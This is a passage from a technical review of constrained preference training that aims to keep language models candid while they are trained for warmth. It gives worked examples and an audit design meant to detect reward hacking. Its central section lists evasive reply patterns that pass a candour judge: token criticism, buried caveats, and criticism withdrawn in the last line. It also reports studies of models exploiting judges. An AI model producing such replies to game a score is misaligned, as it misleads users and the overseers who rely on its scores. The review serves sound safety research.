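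Lag-DPO's other results outside PersonaKnob were good. On XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, it refused 64.3% of the dangerous requests, up from 38.0% before training, and answered 98.0% of the harmless ones. The appendix introduces these results with a sentence left over from drafting, "Here's the rewritten section with actual numbers filled in". Wang and colleagues have released their code and data, and a team that wants to rely on the figures should reproduce them first.

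### What the tolerance and step size changed

Wang and colleagues varied the tolerance and the multiplier's step size on Qwen3-4B. The effect of each setting depends on the initial loss. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every DPO loss starts at −log σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693.

The run is also short, with about 250 updates from three passes through 1,331 examples in batches of 16. The third column of the table gives an estimate of how far a multiplier would rise if its loss stayed at 0.693. Multipliers would normally end lower, because the losses should fall.

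| Tolerance ε | Step size η | Estimated λ after 250 updates | A | T | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 14.54 | 13.05 | 4.89 | 3.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 | 13.47 | −4.10 | 3.24 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 3.09 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 4.51 | 4.80 | 3.24 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 4.8 | −2.05 | 11.62 | 3.04 | 3.51 |

With a tolerance of 0.8, the constraints are already met at the start of training, so the multipliers stay at zero unless a loss gets worse. While they are zero, the objective is the same as multi-negative DPO apart from a constant factor. The scores match that prediction fairly well, including the poor result for T.

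A tolerance of 0 can never be met, because the DPO loss reaches zero only if the reference reply becomes infinitely more likely relative to the negative one. All the multipliers therefore rise throughout the run. Wang and colleagues say that training stalls because it is over-constrained. But the multipliers would still be far below their cap of 10, so excessively large multipliers are unlikely to explain the weak scores.

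With a step size of 0.10, a multiplier can grow large within a few dozen updates. In this run, T did well and A fell below its starting level, which would happen if T's loss improved slowly and its multiplier came to dominate. Wang and colleagues describe the run as unstable, and its standard errors were much larger for most qualities.

Mathematically, a step size of 0.001 should barely move the multipliers from zero, so the run should resemble the one with a tolerance of 0.8. Instead, A was 9 points lower and T was 9 points higher. Some losses may have risen far above their starting value, or the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. If chance alone can move a score by 9 points, many of the differences between methods in this study are not reliable.

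### Mixing warm and firm examples

A simpler approach is to fine-tune on examples whose tone varies with the situation. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, built a set of 4,803 such examples. Emotional support prompts made up 16.7% of the examples and received warm replies, while prompts dealing with sycophancy made up 14.6% and received firm ones. The rest received direct or professional replies. For comparison, they trained a second version on warm replies to all the same prompts.

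The table gives results for the starting model, the all-warm version and the mixed version, in that order. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and CounselBench rates replies to mental-health questions.

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers | Honesty on MASK | CounselBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% / 3.7% / 9.6% | 50% / 27% / 42% | 3.47 / 3.61 / 3.57 |
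| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% / 6.4% / 7.9% | 31% / 22% / 51% | 3.95 / 3.56 / 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 4.3% / 5.6% / 5.6% | 68% / 55% / 62% | 3.55 / 3.64 / 3.58 |

The mixed version was more honest than the all-warm one on every model, with little or no loss in counselling quality. But all three models still gave sycophantic answers more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues also assigned tone by data source rather than by individual message. A user who is both hurt and mistaken needs warmth and correction in the same reply, which this training set was not designed to teach.

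Ibrahim and colleagues found that models became less accurate after warmth training, but Shi and colleagues dispute part of the explanation for this loss. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,870 ordinary ChatGPT conversations without changing the tone, accuracy often fell as much as it did with warm rewrites. Some of the loss may therefore come from the choice of training conversations. Tone seems to matter too, since the all-warm version in the table scored lower on honesty.

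A neutral tone is not a reliable substitute for candour either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a baseline model trained to take no stance. When a user told it that he had cheated on his girlfriend, its reply expressed sympathy for what he was going through but did not address what he had done.

### Fixed weights in a therapy model

The clearest measured trade-off under fixed weights is between empathy and safety. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people with experience of mental-health problems and used their preferences to build simulated patients. Fifty of these compared seven models' replies to 600 questions.

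A model trained with DPO on empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. A model trained with MODPO, which added safety as a second objective, won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. Losing 16 points on empathy to gain about 15 on safety may be worthwhile, but the developers could not choose the level of safety in advance because they used fixed weights on the two objectives.

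The fixed-weight method also gave less protection as the number of goals grew. When Beikzadeh and colleagues trained a model on five therapeutic criteria plus safety, its safety win rate was 52.3%, compared with 46.8% for the starting model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's on every criterion, including safety, although they often disagreed with one another about individual replies. Safety in this study covers clinical risk, so the results do not measure the method's effect on candour.

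### Online training for empathy without a candour floor

Online experiments give a better idea of what a candour floor would have to counteract. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in conversations with simulated users, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model was not told which ones. The researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Klem and Peters also used.

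Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3.1 points according to one judge model and 4.4 according to another. Most settings had three training runs. The judges agreed with human annotators on at least 96% of the replies where the annotators agreed with each other.

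Asking for honesty hardly helped. Training raised endorsement by 11.1 points when at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 12.7 points when they didn't.

Training made the models more likely to endorse posters who were in the right as well as those at fault, so it lowered the threshold for endorsement without reducing the models' ability to distinguish the two groups. This is encouraging for a candour floor, because the multiplier might only need to raise that threshold again. Nobody has tested whether that would work, and the result comes mainly from one small model and one type of simulated user.

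A general quality score would not be enough to replace the floor. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reward with a rating of the whole conversation from a judge that could not see the user's private goal. Having half the users seek validation still raised endorsement by 13.1 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17.4 points under the emotional reward. The judge could see how pleased the users were, which may have influenced its ratings.

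The change did not show up on common benchmarks. ELEPHANT's validation rate, which reflects warmth more than endorsement, did not rise. Scores on SycophancyEval changed by at most about 4 points for the Qwen models. A developer relying on these tests would have concluded that empathy training was harmless.

Shi and colleagues saw a smaller trade-off in a single online training run with a reward centred on empathy. The model's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20% and its rate of non-sycophantic answers fell from 3.6% to 3.1%. For future work, they suggest rewards that score empathy and correctness together.

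### Partial versions of a constraint

Several other projects include parts of the missing experiment. *MOCC-R1* (2026) trains a counselling model with a reward that includes empathy and uses safety as a hard gate. A similar gate for candour would give no reward to any reply whose candour score fell below a minimum. It would need no multiplier, but if every sampled reply to a message failed, the reward would not show which one was closest to passing.

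*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) instead applies a fixed penalty when an emotional-support model chooses an unsafe strategy for a user at high risk. The paper does not claim that this strictly prevents unsafe choices, because the penalty is finite and the model sometimes explores other actions.

Penalties can also be added during training as problems appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists 13 penalties its procedure accepted during a counselling run. One targets inflated praise, such as calling an ordinary remark "powerful", and another layered hedging around a simple question. Both habits can make a reply less candid, but a model could avoid them and still endorse everything the user did.

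*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits its reward for reducing sycophancy into parts for resisting pressure, following the evidence, keeping a consistent position and avoiding flattery, but none for empathy. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a constrained objective with a Lagrange multiplier for emotionally aware systems. Its worked example has only two user states and two actions, and its cost depends on the user's emotional state, not on whether the system gives a candid assessment.

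## Whether the floor still means candour under optimization pressure

A model can meet its candour floor while its candour, as careful human assessors would judge it, gets worse. The risk is greatest when the floor is binding. The optimal policy then scores exactly at the floor, as *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves for constrained reinforcement learning. Training favours the replies that achieve the required score with the least loss of supportiveness.

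The formula for the optimal policy shows which replies those are. For two replies y₁ and y₂ to the same message, with scores r₁, c₁ and r₂, c₂, the odds are

π_λ(y₁|x)/π_λ(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂ + λ · (c₁ − c₂))/β).

If the candour scores are equal, the term with λ vanishes and training shifts the odds towards the more supportive reply. The replies that gain most are therefore those that pass the candour score but still read as validation. Researchers call this exploitation or reward hacking, although it requires no intention on the model's part. There are at least four ways to answer the user who blocked her friend like this:

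- **Token criticism:** "You could have texted her first, I suppose. But you protected your peace, and that was the right call."
- **A buried caveat:** five warm paragraphs about boundaries, with "some people would want to hear her side" in the middle of the fourth.
- **Candour about a trivial flaw:** "To be honest, you should have ordered without her instead of waiting. Blocking her was fair."
- **Criticism withdrawn in the last line:** "Ending the friendship over one late arrival seems too much. Still, if blocking her feels right to you, then it is right."

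Each reply contains something that a scoring model could count as candour, and each leaves the user believing that she was right.

### A fourth reply in the example

Suppose the reply with the token criticism joins the three-reply example. It has a supportiveness reward of 0.95 and a measured candour of 0.8, the same as the kind and candid reply, but its true candour is only 0.2. The reference model gives it 1% of the time and each of the other replies 33% of the time. Its odds against the kind reply are

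(0.01/0.33) · exp(0.15/β),

or about 0.06 at β = 0.2, 0.6 at β = 0.05 and 55 at β = 0.02. Since λ does not appear, no multiplier can separate two replies that have the same candour score.

The table shows the optimal policy under a floor of 0.4, assuming the score is accurate for the other three replies. The blunt reply makes up 3% of the first row and almost none of the other rows.

| β | λ | Validating | Token criticism | Kind and candid | Measured candour | True candour | KL divergence |
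|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 51% | 3% | 44% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 50% | 19% | 31% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.11 | 2.1 |

Measured candour is 0.40 in every row because the multiplier holds it there. When a model exploits a score that training maximizes, the score rises, and a suspicious developer can ask why. A score held at a floor stays flat, so the signs of exploitation appear in the other curves, where they look like improvements. At β = 0.02, token criticism lowers λ from 0.25 to 0.15 and raises average supportiveness from 0.90 to 0.97. A team could easily conclude that its model had learned to be candid while giving up less supportiveness.

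A floor limits how high the candour score goes, but it doesn't control which replies earn the score.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 1%. If the reference model gave the token criticism 10% of the time and each other reply 30%, the odds against the kind reply would already be about 0.7 at β = 0.2. Klem and Peters found heavily softened criticism in many replies from current assistants, so a starting rate well above 1% is plausible.

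### Evidence from scores that training maximizes

None of the experiments below measured exploitation of a candour floor. In most of them, training maximized a score, so their results apply only by analogy to a score used as a constraint.

The best-known demonstration is a few years old. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. When they optimized a policy against a smaller model, its replies first improved by the large model's standard and then got worse, even as the smaller model's score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score under reinforcement learning followed

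d · (u − v · log d),

where u and v are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. This curve peaks at d = exp(u/v − 1). More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the damage.

Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly. The fall in true quality therefore points to other kinds of error. Training could amplify one such error, giving credit for a token criticism.

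Training without a separate reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the results of DPO-style methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Offline training for candour, such as Lag-DPO, is therefore also at risk.

More recent experiments score replies with a language model that applies a written rubric, which is closer to a candour score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same replies to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

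The stronger judge could also be wrong, but a fixed difference in strictness would only shift one curve by a constant, so it can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises.

### What the exploited judges accepted

The closest parallel to token criticism comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the training judge's decisions. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science.

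Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 of these wrong credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases the reply met only part of a criterion. In 34.6% the judge credited something the reply only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. All three errors would help an evasive reply. A candour criterion might require a reply to state the main problem and convey how serious it is, and a token criticism meets at most the first requirement. "There are two sides to every story" implies a problem without stating it. Criticism of when the user ordered dinner makes a related point instead of addressing the main problem.

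Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem, in the rubric, that a better judge did not remove. On the medical run with the strong training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, so adding material raised the score a lot and harming the answer lowered it little. A candour rubric that scores replies only on whether they contain criticism would have the same weakness. These results come from one training run per setting, and Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the results do not prove the rubric's balance caused the decline.

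The same thing can happen when software optimizes a prompt instead of a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so an optimizer rewrote the prompt to make every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. The score rose although the added text meant nothing.

### Which weaknesses training finds

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They multiplied how often the starting model produces a faulty pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. They added 14 patterns, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", to a small model's fine-tuning data, then trained the model on mathematics with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. The model exploited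 a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. In only six of them was it also the pattern the judge accepted most often.

A batch of 256 replies would contain about 2.6 copies of the token criticism in the example. If the judge passed 80% of them, the exposure would be about 2.0 per batch. The lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in the main runs was 1.92, also for batches of 256. The two figures are close by coincidence, because the threshold comes from one small mathematics model trained with no KL penalty. The method is more useful than this threshold. Before training, developers can write examples of each evasive pattern, measure how often the candour score passes them, and count how often the reference model produces them unprompted.

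Reassuringly, Lyu and colleagues also found that without the added patterns, no run showed any exploitation in 300 steps, since the starting model almost never wrote those patterns on its own. Token criticism is different because assistants already write it as ordinary polite prose.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaws in the judge instead, adding a bonus to the reward whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when good answers already often contained the feature. This is a bad sign for candour, because kind and candid replies also contain reassurance and gentle wording, and training that rewards them could make the same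 wording more common in evasive replies.

Training with a judge that rewards self-praise can greatly reduce a model's performance. A Qwen3-4B model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training with a clean judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

### Evidence from constrained scores

Fewer studies have constrained the imperfect score during training. The closest one on language models is Moskovitz and colleagues' work on proxy points, but its automatic measures of quality could not show whether the replies that met a threshold actually had the property being scored.

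Later work on harmlessness often leaves the same question open. Chittepu and colleagues plot the harmfulness of individual HC-RLHF replies using scores from the cost model they trained for the method. The plot shows compliance with the measured limit, but true compliance could be lower.

In one result from outside language models, errors in estimating a constraint made a system too cautious. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a simulated planner had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. When its estimate of the safety margin was noisy or shifted, it treated safe areas as dangerous and stopped short of the goal. For candour, the equivalent would be a score that wrongly fails good replies and makes the model harsher than necessary. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026)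 addresses the opposite error, in which an agent underestimates how unsafe its actions are. Correcting that error significantly reduced constraint violations during training.

Errors in a constraint can make it reject good replies or pass evasive ones. With a supportiveness reward, passing evasive replies is the greater worry, because the reward pushes the model towards evasive replies that pass by mistake, while nothing in the objective pushes it towards good replies that fail.

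### Retraining the score on new replies

The most direct remedy is to collect human labels for the policy's current replies and retrain the candour score on them. If the new score gives the token criticism its true value of 0.2, its odds against the kind reply become

(0.01/0.33) · exp((0.15 − 0.6 · λ)/β).

The multiplier λ now affects the result. With a floor of 0.4 and β = 0.02, it settles near 0.25, the exponent is close to zero, and the odds fall from 55 to about 0.03. True candour returns to 0.40. Safe RLHF, which uses repeated rounds of labelling, is a practical precedent for this remedy.

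One round of repair is unlikely to be enough. Lyu and colleagues imitated a repair in four runs by rejecting one faulty pattern with a fixed rule, and in every run training exploited a different pattern. A team that revises its score to reject token criticism should expect more buried caveats next.

A random sample of replies may contain few exploits, so developers should also oversample for labelling the replies that pass the candour check with the highest supportiveness rewards, where a judge's error would be rewarded most. The labelled replies should cover a broad set of messages. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories its developers used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

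### Using several judges

A second judge helps if it catches what the first one misses, but how developers combine the scores also matters. Suppose the first judge still gives the token criticism 0.8, the second gives it 0.2, and they agree about everything else. With β = 0.02 and a floor of 0.4 on the average of the two scores, true candour is 0.29, compared with 0.11 with the first judge alone, but the token criticism still makes up 38% of replies. If the floor applies to the lower score instead, true candour is 0.40.

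Using the lower of the two judges' scores also fails more candid replies. If each judge wrongly fails 10% of candid replies, and their mistakes are independent, 19% will fail under the lower score.

Independent judges are hard to get. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges came from different laboratories but tended to reject the same correct answers, notably those about the capitals of former states. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges still taught two models to refuse questions about 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

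These were wrong rejections of facts, but judges may well also share a tendency to reward token criticism, because they were trained on similar text and follow similar rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of errors in their weak and strong judges, although the strong judge made about a seventh as many. Before relying on a panel, developers should test each judge on a set of known exploits and count how many exploits fool every judge.

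Yue and Vance also found that mistakes about single answers mostly did not spread beyond the questions the model had trained on, but the form of rewarded answers did. In all eight runs with a grader that favoured long answers, the model's answers to new questions became longer. Token criticism is also part of an answer's form, so a model that learns to include it when discussing quarrels between friends could do the same when discussing business plans.

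### Raising the KL penalty

In the example, raising β from 0.02 to 0.2 increases true candour from 0.11 to 0.38. This works because the token criticism is rare in the reference model. The penalty protects much less against evasions that the reference model already uses often.

Experiments disagree on how much a KL penalty helps. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics quickly exploited a small language-model judge, and its accuracy peaked early while its score rose sharply. A KL penalty prevented most of this. So did a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which left the model more accurate than the KL penalty did. Gao and colleagues, however, found that a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the reference model, the replies were no better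 than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The two findings are compatible. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it does not distinguish honest high-scoring replies from dishonest ones. Yue and Vance's models were also trained with a KL penalty and still picked up their judges' blind spots.

How far is safe depends on the data behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable improvement grows roughly as

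√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use. The sensible K therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. By that rule, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Aouad and colleagues studied a maximized reward and an idealized selection problem, so a candour team can borrow the slow rate of growth but should not borrow a particular budget. A team that doubles its labels has earned very little extra optimization.

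### Raising the floor

Raising the floor to offset an inflated score does not change the odds between the token criticism and the kind reply. At β = 0.05, raising it from 0.4 to 0.79 increases the share of token criticism from 19% to 37%. True candour also rises, from 0.29 to 0.57, because both replies displace plain validation, but the gap between measured and true candour doubles from 0.11 to 0.22. At β = 0.02, true candour reaches only 0.21 with the floor at 0.79.

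Above 0.8, a higher floor mainly brings in blunt replies, as it did before the token criticism joined the example.

### Scoring what the user learns

The remaining option is to change what the score measures, from whether a reply contains criticism to what the user would understand after reading it. A model can easily add a sentence of criticism, but the user's understanding depends on the whole reply.

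To build such a score, developers write down the assessment that the evidence supports before seeing any reply. For the blocked friend, it could be: "You don't yet know why she was late, and ending the friendship on that basis is a large step." A reader model is then given the message and the reply, and answers three questions as the user might. Was I right? What is the main problem, if there is one? What should I do next? A second model compares these answers with the written assessment. After the token criticism, the reader model would probably answer that blocking was the right call, and the reply would fail. The same test should catch criticism withdrawn in the last line and candour about the dinner order.

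A buried caveat is a harder case, because a language model reads the fourth paragraph as carefully as the first, while an upset person may not. The reader model would also be another judge that training could exploit. Writing the assessments takes skill, and reasonable people would assess many quarrels differently. Despite these problems, Mahmoud and colleagues' results favour this approach over better checking alone, since their strongest judges still ranked worse answers higher when the rubric used the wrong criteria.

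Another measure, which takes less effort, is to make the model less able to rely on any single criterion. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. On science questions, this raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to about 57%, although the best scores during training were similar with and without it. Their method always keeps at least three criteria, so a candour rubric with only three conditions for passing would need more conditions to benefit.

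### An audit that training cannot reach

Whatever combination of remedies a team chooses, it needs evidence from outside the training loop.

The audit relies mainly on human ratings at regular checkpoints. Assessors should see only the message and the reply, without scores or checkpoint numbers. Each session should mix replies from several checkpoints with some from the reference model, so that a change in the assessors' standards affects them all alike. Besides applying the rubric, assessors should record what the user would conclude about her own conduct. Items from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* can supplement this, but a reply with only a token criticism might score well on some of them, such as whether the chatbot "questioned A's assumptions".

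Between these sessions, a judge never used in training can run much more often. Yang and colleagues' interval of 20 steps is reasonable. Their stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per word as the training judge, which is affordable for a few hundred audit replies but not for every training reply. The audit judge should come from a different model family and ideally not use the training rubric.

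Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning signal that needs no judge. They placed the rubric in the trained model's instructions, generated replies, and measured how likely the same model was to write those replies without the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and with the weak judges it stopped improving midway through training. A candour team could use it to decide when to bring forward the next human audit, though it would not reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

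Paired prompts test whether the assistant responds to the merits of a case. In both versions, the user has blocked a friend. In one, the friend was forty minutes late once. In the other, she arrived on time but mocked the user in front of the other guests, after two earlier conversations about the same behaviour. The length, tone and final question stay the same. Suppose a model endorses the blocking in 90% of justified cases and 20% of unjustified ones, a difference of 70 points. If training moves those rates to 95% and 70%, the difference shrinks to 25 points, even if every reply now includes some criticism. The pairs also catch a model that has learned to find fault with everyone.

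A reader test measures whether people understand the problem. One group reads only the user's message. Another reads the message and a reply once, at normal speed, and then answers without looking back. Both groups say what the main problem is and how serious it seems. If 30% of the first group identify the problem, compared with 75% of those who read the kind reply and 35% of those who read the token criticism, the kind reply has added 45 percentage points and the token criticism 5. This is the best test for buried caveats. Test readers are less upset than the user who wrote the message, so the results probably overstate what she would take in.

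The last part consists of long conversations in which a scripted or simulated user objects to the assessment for perhaps ten turns without adding evidence, saying "You don't know her like I do" and later "I thought you were on my side". Assessors judge the assistant's position at the end, because a model can pass on its first reply and abandon the criticism three turns later. In some conversations, the user should reveal a fact that justifies the blocking, and the assistant should then change its assessment.

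### The plot and the stopping rule

The audit results belong on one plot, with KL divergence from the reference model on the horizontal axis and the gap

G = (measured candour) − (true candour)

on the vertical axis. Both averages must come from the same replies. In the four-reply example, G is 0.02 at a divergence of 0.30, 0.11 at 0.75 and 0.29 at 2.1. The candour score may be somewhat generous from the start, so the warning sign is growth in G since the first checkpoint. Each group of prompts with its own floor needs its own curve.

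Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, since reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement. They add that a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour. The plot is therefore suited to comparing checkpoints from one method, and a low divergence does not justify skipping an audit.

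Developers should write the stopping rule before training starts, when they have no finished model to defend. Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted flaws offer a template. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the shortcut had passed preset thresholds. A team that wants to prevent harm can be stricter and stop when either signal passes its threshold:

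1. G has grown by more than 0.05 at two consecutive audits.
2. Assessors judge that more than 10% of the replies that pass the candour score are validation in substance.

The numbers are starting points, and the audit must include enough replies to support them. Suppose the difference between the score and the human judgement has a standard deviation of 0.4 across replies. With 400 replies per checkpoint, the growth in G between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.028, so a rise of 0.05 could easily be chance. With 1,000 replies per checkpoint, the standard error falls to about 0.018.

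When either condition is met, the team should return to the last checkpoint that passed, label the replies that caused the failure, and retrain and recalibrate the candour score before continuing. It should not relax the thresholds. If the team uses any audit messages or ratings to retrain the score, it must replace them with new ones before the next audit.
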